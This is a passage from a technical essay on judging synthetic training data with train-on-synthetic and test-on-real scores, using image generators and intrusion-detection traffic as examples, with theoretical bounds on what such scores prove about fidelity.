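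Adamkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the class names with detailed captions of real photographs. TSTR improved and the gap between the two scores narrowed, which suggests that a lack of variety had caused much of the gap. Fine texture hardly improved, so lack of variety was not the only problem. The method also requires real photographs, which people who rely on synthetic data often don't have.

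### Artefacts that do and don't spoil training

Synthetic data can be good for training and yet confuse a classifier trained on real examples. The experiment with black and white dots suggests why. The dots were unrelated to the class of the image, so a classifier trained on dotted images could learn to ignore them, and it still worked on clean ones. A classifier trained on clean images never had to learn to ignore dots, so they could confuse it.

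The same could happen with network traffic. Each packet carries a time-to-live value, a counter whose starting point depends partly on the sender's operating system. If a simulator fills in this field at random, a classifier trained on the simulated traffic will ignore it and lose only the accuracy the field would have added, but a classifier trained on real traffic may rely on it and mislabel many simulated records.

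The result is different if the artefact depends on the label. Suppose all the simulated attacks come from one machine, and its packets share an unusual time-to-live value. A classifier trained on this traffic can learn to detect that value instead of the attack, so TSTR drops sharply. A classifier trained on real traffic uses other features, so TRTS may stay high. Missing variety produces the same pattern of scores, but here the simulated attacks may be varied enough.

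Ravuri and Vinyals describe an extreme case of harmless noise, in which a generator produces perfect examples part of the time and noise that resembles no real data the rest of the time. Suppose half of its output is noise with random labels, the task has two equally common classes, and TRTR is 95%. TRTS is then about 72.5%, the average of 95% and 50%. TSTR can stay near 95%, because a flexible classifier can learn the noise without changing how it treats real records. Such data would be fine for training a classifier but bad for testing one.

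None of the generators that Shmelkov and colleagues tested clearly showed this pattern. DCGAN, an older GAN, came closest, with a TSTR of 65.0% and a TRTS of 58.2% on CIFAR-10, but both scores were far below the 92.8% baseline.

### When both scores are low

Shmelkov and colleagues tried a second GAN, WGAN-GP, on ImageNet. It scored 0.1% on both tests, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

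*Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, 2026) reports an equally complete failure in security data. The study used about 170,000 records from four public intrusion datasets, covering 43 kinds of attack plus benign traffic. One of its generators, PATE-CTGAN, protects privacy by limiting what it can learn about any single record. A random forest trained and tested on real data had a recall of 95.6%. With the PATE-CTGAN data, its recall was 3.6% for TSTR and 0.02% for TRTS.

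Simple statistical checks would have missed this. A test comparing the column averages of the real and synthetic data found no significant difference (p = 0.99), nor did a test of how the columns vary together (p = 0.14). Only a test comparing the full distributions found a significant difference between the PATE-CTGAN data and the real data.

Low scores alone don't show whether the problem is in the inputs or the labels. The exception is accuracy far below 50% in a two-class task, which suggests that the labels are swapped.

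### When TRTS beats the baseline

Real test sets include odd and borderline cases, and classifiers get some of them wrong. If a classifier does better on synthetic records than on held-out real ones, the synthetic set probably has fewer hard cases or contains near-copies of records the classifier was trained on.

Ravuri and Vinyals showed how harmful overly typical examples can be. Their generator, BigGAN-deep, has a setting that keeps its random inputs close to the centre of their range, which makes the images cleaner but less varied. TSTR was 5.1% at the narrowest setting and 42.7% at the best one, while training on real images gave 73.1%. They did not report TRTS, but they reported the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier trained on real images labels the generated ones confidently and uses many different labels. The Inception Score was 339 at the narrowest setting, higher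 than the 332 for real photographs, and only 109 at the setting with the best TSTR.

Signs of copying can be much harder to see in the scores. Zarkadis and Douligeris ran both tests on three generators besides PATE-CTGAN, and all three had a TRTS recall of 96.5–96.6%, only about a point above the TRTR recall of 95.6%. But the random forest's recall on its own training records was also 96.6%. It did about as well on the synthetic records as on the records it was trained on, which is what we would expect if the synthetic records were near-copies.

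Two of the three generators, a small language model and one built from decision trees, also had identical TRTS scores, to two decimal places, and identical TSTR scores on the real test set. This is unlikely unless both generators stayed very close to the training data or the tables contain a mistake. Zarkadis and Douligeris took the close match between the scores as a sign of quality and variety, although their own nearest-neighbour test also pointed to overfitting.

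### A missing attack family

Suppose that 60% of real attacks are flooding, 30% are password guessing and 10% are quiet data theft, in which an intruder copies files out slowly to avoid notice. A classifier catches 95% of attacks from the families it was trained on and none from the others. The generator produces perfectly realistic flooding and password guessing but never produces data theft.

| Family | Share of real attacks | TRTR recall | TRTS recall | TSTR recall |
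|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Password guessing | 30% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Data theft | 10% | 95% | no records | 0% |
| All attacks | 100% | 95% | 95% | 85.5% |

Out of 1,000 real attacks, the classifier trained on synthetic data catches 570 floods, 285 cases of password guessing and none of the 100 thefts. The overall TRTS recall does not show that this classifier misses every theft.

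TSTR does fall here, but only because data theft is fairly common in the example. The drop equals the recall on known families times the missing family's share of attacks. If thefts made up 1% of attacks, TSTR recall would be 94.05%, less than one point below the baseline. The data would pass a test that allows a two-point drop even though the detector missed every theft, and theft may well be the attack that harms the operator most. Readers therefore need to check both scores for each attack family.

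A table of TRTS scores by attack family would at least show an empty cell for any family missing from the synthetic data. It would not reveal that a generator had produced floods and labelled them as data theft. A classifier that only separates attacks from benign traffic would flag 95% of those records as attacks, so the TRTS score for theft would also be high. To catch the error, the analyst needs either a classifier that predicts the attack family or the TSTR result on real thefts.

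Such holes occur in practice. BigGAN-deep had a TSTR of 42.7%, but accuracy was zero on four classes (balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas), and on six others the synthetic images did slightly better than real ones. In *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026), data from the weakest generator lowered accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.88, but F1 fell from 0.64 to zero because the classifier caught no positive cases. A single attack-or-benign figure, such as the F1-macro of 0.96 that Vela and Pellicer report on CICIDS2017, could hide a similar hole.

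A small number of real records is enough to expose a gap in coverage. If a detector misses all 20 independent thefts in a test, its recall on theft is below 14% with 95% confidence.

The distance between real and synthetic examples can suggest which families will score worse. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, trained classifiers on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion and tested them on CIFAR-10. They used a separate neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between each class's average synthetic image and its average real one. Classes with larger distances tended to score worse. Frogs were among the worst, and the classifiers often misclassified real frogs as birds or cats.

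### Training a classifier to tell real from synthetic

Several of these patterns have more than one possible cause, and a real-versus-synthetic classifier can help to separate them. It works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic records, with the same mix of classes.
2. Label each record "real" or "synthetic" and split the whole collection into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to predict this new label, and compute its AUROC on the test part.

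The best AUROC here is 0.5, the score of random guessing. *TabSCM* (2026) converts the AUROC to 1 − (2 × AUROC − 1), so that 1 is the best result and 0 the worst. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) recommends boosted decision trees such as XGBoost for tables. The real records should be ones the generator was not trained on, because otherwise a generator that copies its training data would get an excellent result.

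A weak classifier can be misleading. Zarkadis and Douligeris got an AUROC of 0.63 with logistic regression on the PATE-CTGAN data, which might seem tolerable, but a random forest separated the same data perfectly. For the other three generators, the random forest's AUROC was 0.64 to 0.65.

The most useful information is often which features distinguish the synthetic records from the real ones. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* uses standard methods for explaining a model's predictions to find which features a classifier relied on to tell the two apart. Suppose TSTR is high, TRTS is low, and the classifier relied on a column of packet counts that has decimals in the synthetic data. The analyst can round the column and run TRTS again. If the score recovers, the decimals caused the low score.

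When both scores are low, it helps to run the test twice, once on the inputs alone and once with the attack label as an extra column. If the AUROC is near 0.5 without the label and much higher with it, the inputs are realistic but carry the wrong labels. If it is high even without the label, the inputs are unrealistic, and the labels may be wrong too.

The test is very poor at detecting that a rare family is missing. If a share w of the real records belongs to a family that the generator never produces, and it reproduces everything else perfectly, the highest possible AUROC is (1 + w)/2. In the data-theft example, if attacks are 1% of all traffic, thefts are 0.1% of it, and the AUROC can't exceed 0.5005. On attacks alone, the limit is 0.55. An analyst should therefore run the test on the attacks separately, but even then a result near 0.5 doesn't show that every family is present.

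### Measuring coverage

Measures of precision and coverage separate realism from variety without training a classifier on the task. The version that Adamkiewicz and colleagues used draws a small neighbourhood around each real example, usually out to about its fifth-nearest real neighbour. *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one synthetic example. *Density* reflects how many synthetic examples fall inside them. *TabSCM* uses another such pair, alpha-precision and beta-recall.

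High density with low coverage means the generator concentrates its output in a few regions. If both are low, much of the output lies away from the real data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that many of their worst generators had high density with low coverage, while a few, including Stable Diffusion XL, were low on both measures. TSTR scores tended to rise with coverage.

For security data, coverage should again be computed for each attack family. In the data-theft example, coverage could be as high as 90% across all attacks but would be near zero for thefts. If the generator produced only blatant thefts, such as one huge upload at midnight, coverage of thefts would be low but not zero, and density might be high around the few blatant cases in the real data.

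These measures have serious weaknesses. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of them on artificial data where the right answer was known. In one check, the synthetic data gradually lost nine of the ten clusters in the real data. Another added a column with a few extremely large values, which matters for traffic because byte counts often include such values. Every measure failed many of the checks, and *Position* concludes that none is suitable for judging a generator in absolute terms.

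*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes new versions of the measures in response and runs them on the same benchmark. Its results for the older measures differed from the original results in seven places, and the runs used different random seeds, so a single pass or fail in this benchmark deserves little weight.

A partial remedy is to compute the same measure for a second set of real records, equal in size to the synthetic set. If the real records cover 93% of the neighbourhoods and the synthetic ones cover 60%, the difference is informative even if the ideal score is unknown. The comparison's quality still depends on how distance is defined, so the analyst should first rescale columns with extreme values.

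### Testing for memorisation

Most tests for copying compare how close the synthetic records are to the generator's training data and to real records held out from training. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) finds the nearest real neighbour of each synthetic record and counts how often that neighbour is in the training set. If the real data are split into 80% training and 20% held-out records, about 80% of the nearest neighbours should be training records by chance. If 92% were, that would be 12 points above the expected share, which would suggest copying.

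Arroyo Galende and colleagues instead measure the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, do the same for held-out real records, and compare the two sets of distances. If the synthetic records are generally closer, the generator may have memorised some of its training data.

Zarkadis and Douligeris divided the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest real record by the distance to its second nearest. A low ratio means the synthetic record is unusually close to one real record. For the three generators with high TRTS scores, the ratio was about 0.61 against the training data and 0.72 against the test data, a difference well above the limit of 0.04 they had set. The ratios for PATE-CTGAN were 0.96 and 0.97; it had copied nothing, but had also learned almost nothing.

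Averages can hide a small amount of copying. If 1% of the synthetic records are exact copies of training records, the share of synthetic records whose nearest neighbour is in the training set rises only from 80% to 80.2%, so it helps to list the exact matches and the smallest distances separately. Some exact matches are expected, though, because real traffic repeats itself. If 5% of held-out real records exactly match a training record, a 5% match rate among the synthetic records doesn't by itself suggest copying.

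A clean result is also weak evidence of privacy, and *The DCR Delusion* (2025) criticises the use of these distances to assess it. If TRTS is above the baseline and there is no sign of copying, the more likely explanation is that the synthetic examples are overly typical.

### Drawing more synthetic data

When TSTR is low, an analyst can train on larger and larger synthetic sets and plot the score against their size. If the score is still rising, more data may help, but if it has levelled off below TRTR, more data from the same generator will not improve this classifier.

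On CIFAR-10, SNGAN's TSTR score levelled off at 15,000 to 20,000 generated images and DCGAN's at about 5,000. On CIFAR-100, no generator's score improved beyond 25,000 images. Shmelkov and colleagues suggest comparing these scores with those from training on real image sets of various sizes. SNGAN's TSTR score on CIFAR-10 was 82.2%, while training on 5,000 real photographs gave 80.9% and on 10,000 gave 85.8%. For this classifier, SNGAN's images were therefore as useful for training as between 5,000 and 10,000 real photographs, however many it generated.

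Each point on the curve needs several training runs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), scores varied much more from run to run after training on small synthetic sets than after training on real sets of the same size. The synthetic-trained scores also seemed to improve a little more slowly as the sets grew. The paper recommends using far more synthetic records than real ones, which is sensible as long as the curve is still rising.

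With prompted generators, the number of different prompts matters as well as the number of outputs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tried 100 captions per class with five images from each, instead of a new caption for every image. The models that depended most on detailed captions then gained less from extra images.

Another way to measure variety is to count duplicates. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) lists this as the birthday paradox test, named after the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. If a generator chooses evenly among N distinct records, a sample of s records contains about s²/(2N) matching pairs. Five matching pairs in a sample of 1,000 would suggest about 100,000 distinct records, and 50 pairs only about 10,000. For network traffic, the analyst should compare the count with the count in a real sample of the same size.

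It is also best to draw a separate curve for each attack family. In the data-theft example, separate curves would show recall reaching 95% for flooding and password guessing but staying at zero for data theft, which can only be fixed by adding thefts from another source. The overall curve would show only that recall levels off at 85.5%, which might look like a general lack of variety.

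## What a pass or a failure proves about fidelity

The patterns in the scores suggest what may be wrong with a synthetic dataset, but a large enough gap proves only that the real distribution P and the synthetic distribution Q differ. The absence of a gap proves almost nothing about whether they match.

### What a gap proves

Write R_P(f) for the error of a classifier f on P, which is the probability that f gives the wrong label to a case drawn from P. R_Q(f) is its error on Q. Within a fixed class of classifiers, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, let f_P be the one with the lowest error on P and f_Q the one with the lowest error on Q. With unlimited data and perfect training, the four errors are:

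- TRTR: R_P(f_P)
- TRTS: R_Q(f_P)
- TSTR: R_P(f_Q)
- TSTS: R_Q(f_Q)

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of input-label pairs. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The bound for TRTS follows directly. "f_P gives the wrong label" is an event, with probability R_P(f_P) under P and R_Q(f_P) under Q, so

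|R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P)| ≤ TV.

TSTR takes three steps, because the classifier changes as well as the training data:

1. R_P(f_Q) ≤ R_Q(f_Q) + TV, by the same argument applied to f_Q.
2. R_Q(f_Q) ≤ R_Q(f_P), because f_Q is the best classifier on Q.
3. R_Q(f_P) ≤ R_P(f_P) + TV, by the bound for TRTS.

Since f_P is the best classifier on P, the TSTR error can't be lower than the TRTR error, and so

0 ≤ R_P(f_Q) − R_P(f_P) ≤ 2TV.

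The factor of two is necessary. Suppose the class contains only two classifiers, one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. Attacks make up 60% of the real cases and just under half of the synthetic ones, and the data are otherwise alike, so TV is just over 0.10. Training on the synthetic data selects the classifier that flags nothing. Its error on real data is 60%, compared with 40% for the other classifier, a gap of 20 points, which is just under twice the TV.

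A 15-point gap proves that TV is at least 0.15 if the test is TRTS, but only that it is at least 0.075 if the test is TSTR. Comparing TSTR with TSTS often gives a better bound, because both scores come from the same classifier and the gap is not halved. For the Qwen-Image classifiers of Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the gap between TSTS (97.9%) and TSTR (9.9%) proves that TV is at least 0.88. Comparing TSTR with the real baseline would give a bound of only 0.32.

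These derivations assume the best possible classifiers, which finite training sets may not produce, but the basic conclusion still holds. If Q equaled P, a synthetic training set would be equivalent to another real training set of the same size, so TSTR and TRTR scores would differ only by chance. A difference too large to be chance therefore proves that Q differs from P.

Estimating the size of the mismatch from a TSTR gap is harder. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023) show in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* that the measured gap can differ from the gap between f_Q and f_P by up to Δ₁ + Δ₂. Δ₁ is the share of real cases on which the classifier trained on real data disagrees with f_P, and Δ₂ is the share on which the classifier trained on synthetic data disagrees with f_Q. They simulated four generators and trained a linear classifier on 500 to 32,000 records. Both terms shrank towards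 zero as the training sets grew, and the remaining gap depended on the generator.

A proven mismatch may also be trivial. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign cases. Its overall error rate is 1.3% if attacks make up 3% of the test set and 5.5% if they make up half. The gap proves that the two test sets have different distributions, but they may differ only in the proportion of attacks, which someone chose when generating the data. Computing the error rate separately for attacks and benign cases avoids this problem.

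The bounds apply to error rates, including recall and the false-positive rate if P and Q are restricted to one class, but not to precision. With a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, raising the base rate from 1% to 2% changes TV by 0.01 but raises precision from 50% to 67%.

Some mismatches are deliberate. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, list several reasons to make Q differ from P, such as producing extra examples of a rare class. Differential privacy also forces a difference, because it requires random noise to limit how much any single record can influence the output. A failed test therefore proves that the synthetic data differ from the real sample, but not that they are useless.

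### Similar bounds for domain adaptation

Researchers in domain adaptation study classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, which is what TSTR tests. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds a classifier's error on the new distribution by the sum of its error on the old one, a distance between the two input distributions, and the difference between their labelling rules. That distance is twice the TV used here, so the factors of two need care when comparing papers. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) derives a version closer to the TSTR bound. It compares the trained classifier with the best one in its class on the new distribution, and includes 2TV for the inputs, a term for differences in labelling and a term for the limited size of the training set.

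TV has two drawbacks in practice. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. It also counts every difference between them, including differences that have no effect on any classifier in the class. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only events of the form "these two classifiers disagree", and take d to be the largest difference in probability over all such events. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound becomes

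R_P(f) ≤ R_Q(f) + d + λ,

where λ is the lowest total error, on P plus on Q, that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

An analyst can estimate d without labels but needs labelled real data to learn anything about λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows why λ matters. In a simple example, closely spaced points along a line alternate between synthetic and real, and all the synthetic points are benign while all the real ones are attacks. The classifiers are thresholds. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the synthetic points as of the real ones, so d is close to zero, and a threshold can classify either set perfectly on its own. But a threshold trained on the synthetic points labels everything benign and misses essentially all the real attacks. Without further assumptions, no learning method can rule out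 such failures using only synthetic labels and unlabelled real inputs.

### Four perfect scores from data with nothing in common

An example with a single feature, x, shows how little a pass proves. Suppose that attacks and benign cases are equally common, and that real benign cases all have x = −1 and real attacks all have x = +1. In the synthetic data, benign cases have x = −10 and attacks have x = +10.

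The training method places a threshold halfway between the two groups and flags every case above it. The threshold is 0 for both datasets, so TRTR, TRTS, TSTR and TSTS are all perfect. Yet the distributions don't share a single point, and TV is 1, the highest possible value. (A classifier that tries to tell real records from synthetic ones would separate them perfectly.)

The TRTS pass was certain because any threshold that separates the real groups lies between −1 and +1, so it also separates the synthetic groups. The TSTR pass depended on the training method. A threshold of 5 is also perfect on the synthetic data, but it labels every real attack benign. If the training method picked a threshold at random between −10 and +10, it would fail on real data nine times in ten.

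*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) treats TRTS as a measure of fidelity and argues that if the score matches the real baseline, the synthetic data contain the same statistical relationships as the real data. That is true of one relationship in the example, since positive values indicate attacks in both datasets. But the match doesn't show whether the sizes of the values are realistic, or whether any other column the classifier ignores is. Equal TRTS and TRTR errors prove only that P and Q give the same probability to one event, "f_P gives the wrong label".

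Ravuri and Vinyals give three reasons why a poor generator can have a good TSTR score:

- The generator may give the right label probabilities for every real input but produce those inputs with the wrong frequencies, or mix them with harmless noise.
- Accuracy depends only on which label the classifier ranks highest. Suppose real data would teach it to give the correct label a probability of 1, but poor synthetic data teach it to give 0.51. Accuracy is 100% in both cases.
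- A generator that memorises its training set gets the same score as the real data.

A measure of the predicted probabilities, such as the Brier score, can detect the problem in the second case. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It would be 0 for the classifier trained on real data and 0.24 for the other. Ravuri and Vinyals found little practical benefit from using it on images, but it could matter more to a security team that sorts alerts by the classifier's score.

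### Why image-quality scores are no substitute

Standard measures of image quality are even less reliable guides to how useful synthetic images are for training. Ravuri and Vinyals compared BigGAN-deep with VQ-VAE-2, a generator that compresses images into a grid of codes and learns to produce new grids. For each generator, they measured the Fréchet inception distance, an image-quality score for which lower is better, and the accuracy on real ImageNet photographs of a classifier trained on the generated images.

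| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| Real photographs, compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 8.7 |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, setting with the best accuracy | 42.7% | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, setting with the best distance | 39.1% | 7.4 |

VQ-VAE-2 trained a much better classifier than BigGAN-deep despite a much worse distance. The rebuilt photographs look nearly identical to the originals and are almost as useful for training, yet one BigGAN-deep setting had a better distance than they did and trained a classifier that was 31 points less accurate. At a lower resolution, a third kind of generator also trained a better classifier than BigGAN-deep (54.1% accuracy against 40.6%) despite a far worse distance (46.1 against 4.2).

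More recent quality measures have similar problems. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used only class names as prompts, TSTR tended to be lower for generators with higher GenEval scores. GenEval measures whether images match the objects, colours, positions and counts specified in the prompt.

Even as a measure of utility, TSTR is limited, because a score doesn't show which synthetic data will be most useful as a supplement to real data. Ravuri and Vinyals tried both replacing the real training set with synthetic images and adding synthetic images to it. The least varied BigGAN-deep images were the worst replacements, but adding them gave a small improvement of about 0.2 points. Adding VQ-VAE-2 images, which were much better replacements, made the classifier worse.

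The score depends on the classifier as well as the generator. PixelCNN is a generator that can calculate how probable an image is under each class, so it can classify images itself by choosing the class that gives the highest probability. It classified 60.1% of real CIFAR-10 images correctly this way, while a separate classifier trained on PixelCNN's generated images classified 64.0% correctly.

### Matching distributions, matching scores and matching rankings

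Xu and colleagues put three requirements for synthetic data in order, from the most demanding to the least:

1. The synthetic distribution matches the real one.
2. Classifiers trained on synthetic data do as well on real cases as classifiers trained on real data.
3. Classifiers trained on synthetic data have the same ranking on real cases as classifiers trained on real data.

With enough data, meeting one requirement guarantees the ones below it, but not the ones above. The train-on-synthetic, test-on-real (TSTR) test checks the second requirement, so passing it can't show that the synthetic data meets the first.

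One of their examples shows how much the inputs can differ. Inputs range from −1 to 1, and in both datasets positive inputs have an 80% chance of being attacks and negative ones a 20% chance. However, 90% of real inputs are positive, compared with 10% of synthetic ones. The best rule for either dataset is to flag positive inputs, and it is wrong 20% of the time on both. All four errors are therefore 20%, although TV is 0.8. Other measures, such as recall, would reveal the difference. The same rule's recall is 97% on the real data and 31% on the synthetic data.

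Unlike inputs can train an equally good classifier under three conditions:

- The class includes the best possible classifier for the real data.
- Wherever a real input is more likely than not to be an attack, the synthetic labels lean the same way, and likewise for benign inputs.
- The synthetic data cover every region in which real cases occur.

Xu and colleagues state this result for any distribution of synthetic inputs, without the third condition, but the one-dimensional example shows that the condition is needed. In that example, the labels are all correct and the class includes a perfect threshold. A threshold of 5 is among the best classifiers on the synthetic data, yet it misses every real attack. In practice, training also requires enough synthetic data, especially in regions where synthetic cases are rare.

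If the class doesn't include the best possible classifier, the details of the synthetic distribution matter more. The general bound on the TSTR gap is

gap ≤ 2D + 4ΛE + 4U.

D measures the difference between the inputs only through two functions that depend on the classifiers. E is the typical error in the synthetic label probabilities, and Λ reflects how often the best classifiers in the class disagree with the best possible ones. U measures the harm from regions where the more likely synthetic label is the wrong one. Because Λ multiplies E, small errors in the label probabilities do no harm if the class is flexible enough and the more likely label is still the right one.

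A very weak classifier can also hide bad labels. Another of their examples allows only two classifiers, "flag everything" and "flag nothing". Two-thirds of the real inputs are positive, and all of these are attacks. The rest are negative and benign. The synthetic inputs have the same distribution, but suppose that 60% of the positive ones and 80% of the negative ones are labelled "attack". Two-thirds of all synthetic cases are still labelled as attacks, so "flag everything" is the better choice for both datasets, and all four errors are one-third. Both tests pass even though the synthetic labels reverse the real pattern, making negative inputs more likely to be attacks than positive ones.

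Fidelity may still matter in most cases, despite these constructions. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, giving the generators more training data tended to reduce both the distance between the distributions and the TSTR gap. The generator that matched the real distribution most closely also produced the most useful data for both a linear classifier and a decision tree.

Ranking detectors correctly requires even less. Suppose that, after training on real data, detector A has an error of 2% and detector B has an error of 10%, the lowest possible for B's model class. After training on synthetic data, A's error on real cases rises to 8%, but B's can't fall below 10%. A still ranks first, even though its error has quadrupled. In general, the ranking stays correct if the better model class's TSTR error is below the worse class's TRTR error.

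A mismatch in the inputs can also reverse the ranking, even if every label is correct. Consider detectors that flag a case if the absolute value of x exceeds a cut-off. Real attacks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and make up 80% of cases, while benign cases are spread evenly from −1 to 0. Class A allows cut-offs from 0 to 1/2, and class B allows only cut-offs from 1/4 to 1/3. With real training data, A's error is 20% and B's is 35%. If attacks are only 20% of the synthetic data, training selects the highest cut-off in each class. On real data, A's error is then 50% and B's is 40%. This example, adapted from another by Xu and colleagues, shows that poor synthetic data can do more harm to a more flexible class.

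Their ranking results compare scores on real test data, so they don't cover an outside researcher who sees only TSTS scores.

### Coverage and the limits of synthetic scores

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk examine the role of coverage more closely. They assume that an input has the same label probabilities in the real and synthetic data, so only the distribution of inputs can differ. This assumption favors synthetic data, because generators in practice also make labelling mistakes.

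Their positive result requires Q to cover P, meaning that any set of inputs with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. It also requires a limit on the density ratio, which is how many times more common a kind of input is in the real data than in the synthetic data. If this ratio never exceeds some number M, their bound on the classifier's excess error (its error above the lowest possible) shrinks at the same rate as with real training data, up to a constant factor.

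This is because excess error on the real data can be at most M times the excess error on the synthetic data. Suppose data theft is 10% of real attacks but only 0.1% of synthetic ones, so M is at least 100. A detector that catches every attack except data theft misses 0.1% of the synthetic attacks and 10% of the real ones. Including every kind of attack in the synthetic data is therefore not enough if some kinds are extremely rare there.

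If the ratio has no upper limit but its average square under Q is finite, learning still works, though the guarantee is much weaker. Ignoring any limits of the model class, halving the bound on the excess error takes 16 times as much data when the ratio has an upper limit and 256 times as much when only its average square is finite. These are worst-case rates, so actual learning may be much faster.

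The negative result concerns real cases that the synthetic data doesn't cover. If the class of classifiers is flexible enough, it contains one that is almost optimal on the synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on those real cases. No test on synthetic data can distinguish this classifier from a good one, however many examples the analyst generates. The threshold of 5 is a mild example of the same problem.

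The problem remains even when the synthetic inputs are very close to the real ones. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one into the other. It can be tiny even when the distributions share no points, so a sufficiently flexible classifier can still treat neighbouring real and synthetic points differently.

Odunlami and colleagues tested this on images. They captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears using a language model that accepts images, then generated 32,200 synthetic counterparts from the captions with four recent image generators. A neural network could tell real images from synthetic ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets hardly overlap.

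They then deliberately trained a bad classifier, using correct labels for the synthetic images and inverted labels for the real ones. The most extreme results were error rates of 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. In effect, a network that can tell real photographs from synthetic ones can learn to misclassify the real ones. If the synthetic data covered the real data, the correct and inverted labels would conflict, and with enough synthetic examples no classifier could score so well on the synthetic images and so badly on the real ones.

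Normal training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. The same study trained 90 networks with different designs, from 14 families, on synthetic images alone. For each generator, networks with lower errors on synthetic images also tended to have lower errors on real ones. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, where the synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in the real error. The synthetic data doesn't determine how a network behaves on other images, so this pattern must come from how neural networks learn.

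A strong correlation makes TSTS useful for predicting which classifier will do better, but estimating the size of the real error still requires real data for calibration. The generators also worked from captions of real photographs, which probably made the synthetic images more representative than images generated from class names alone. Because the experiment used images, it provides no direct evidence about network traffic.

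Smaller experiments in the same study show that training can be unpredictable. The researchers started with identical real and synthetic distributions and gradually moved the synthetic one away, across the boundary between the classes. At one distance, the best training runs still had the lowest possible error, while the worst were no better than guessing. Moving the synthetic data along the boundary, which kept both classes in the training set, harmed the typical run much less. So the effect of poor coverage depends on where the missing cases lie, which is hard to know without real data.

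A guarantee is still possible without coverage if neither the classifier's score nor the true log-odds of an attack (the logarithm of the odds, 0 when attack and benign are equally likely) can change too quickly from one input to the next. Each correctly classified synthetic point then has a region around it where the classifier must also be right. The region's radius is the smaller of two numbers: the size of the classifier's score at that point divided by the score's maximum slope, and the size of the true log-odds there divided by their maximum slope. The excess error on real data is at most the share of real cases outside all these regions.

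This explains the one-dimensional example. Suppose the classifier's score and the true log-odds both follow steep straight lines. With a threshold of 0, the regions around −10 and +10 have a radius of 10, so they include the real points at −1 and +1. Raising the threshold to 5 shrinks the radius around +10 to 5, which leaves out the real attacks at +1. The guarantee is hard to use in practice because nobody knows how quickly the true log-odds change.

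*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a generalization bound for classifiers trained on real and synthetic data together. The bound requires the classifier to treat real and synthetic examples as similar, even if they are far apart by other measures. For example, a classifier with a threshold of 0 treats −1 and −10 the same. Synthetic data can therefore score well despite differences from real data that the classifier ignores.

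### Turning the pair into a test of fidelity

Comparing one classifier's error on real and synthetic data checks a single event, that the classifier is wrong. To make the pair a test of fidelity, an analyst has to check many such events, using a rich set of tasks and classifiers. If P and Q agreed to within ε on every possible event, and not only on those checked, TV would be at most ε.

To show fidelity, the tasks must vary as well as the classifiers. If the labels in a single task are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, every classifier has an error of 50% on both datasets, however different the inputs are. One way to vary the tasks is to predict each column of a traffic record from the others. An analyst could predict the protocol from the packet sizes, then the duration of a connection from the protocol and the byte count.

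The classifiers need to vary because each kind responds to different features. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one kind on depth maps, which show a scene's shapes and layout but not its texture, and another on 9-by-9-pixel patches, which show texture but little of the overall shape. The gap between real and synthetic training data was much smaller for the depth maps, so testing only the depth-map classifiers would have missed much of the difference.

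Simple statistical summaries have the same weakness. *What fidelity metrics miss* (2026) discusses an evaluation of synthetic educational data that compares 24 summary statistics. A generator with no information about how the variables are related could match all 24. Adding more summaries of single variables would not help, because they don't measure these relationships.

Checking many tasks and classifiers takes relatively few extra test records. With 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic test records, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a single classifier's measured error rates on the two sets are both within 1.5 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. For 1,000 combinations of task and classifier at once, the margin grows only to 2.4 points. This assumes the test records are independent.

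At that margin, the gap between the two errors could still be off by nearly five points, so rare attack families need separate comparisons. Even then, a pass applies only to the events that these tasks and classifiers can detect.

An analyst who cares only about utility can use a much smaller set. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends testing synthetic data with a model as close as possible to the one that will use it, and notes that academic studies often use simpler classifiers. If a company plans to train one intrusion detector, that detector's TSTR score is more useful than agreement across a thousand others. But if the company releases the data to others, it can't know which tasks and classifiers they will choose, so it needs the broader test.

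## A worked case: synthetic network traffic for intrusion detection

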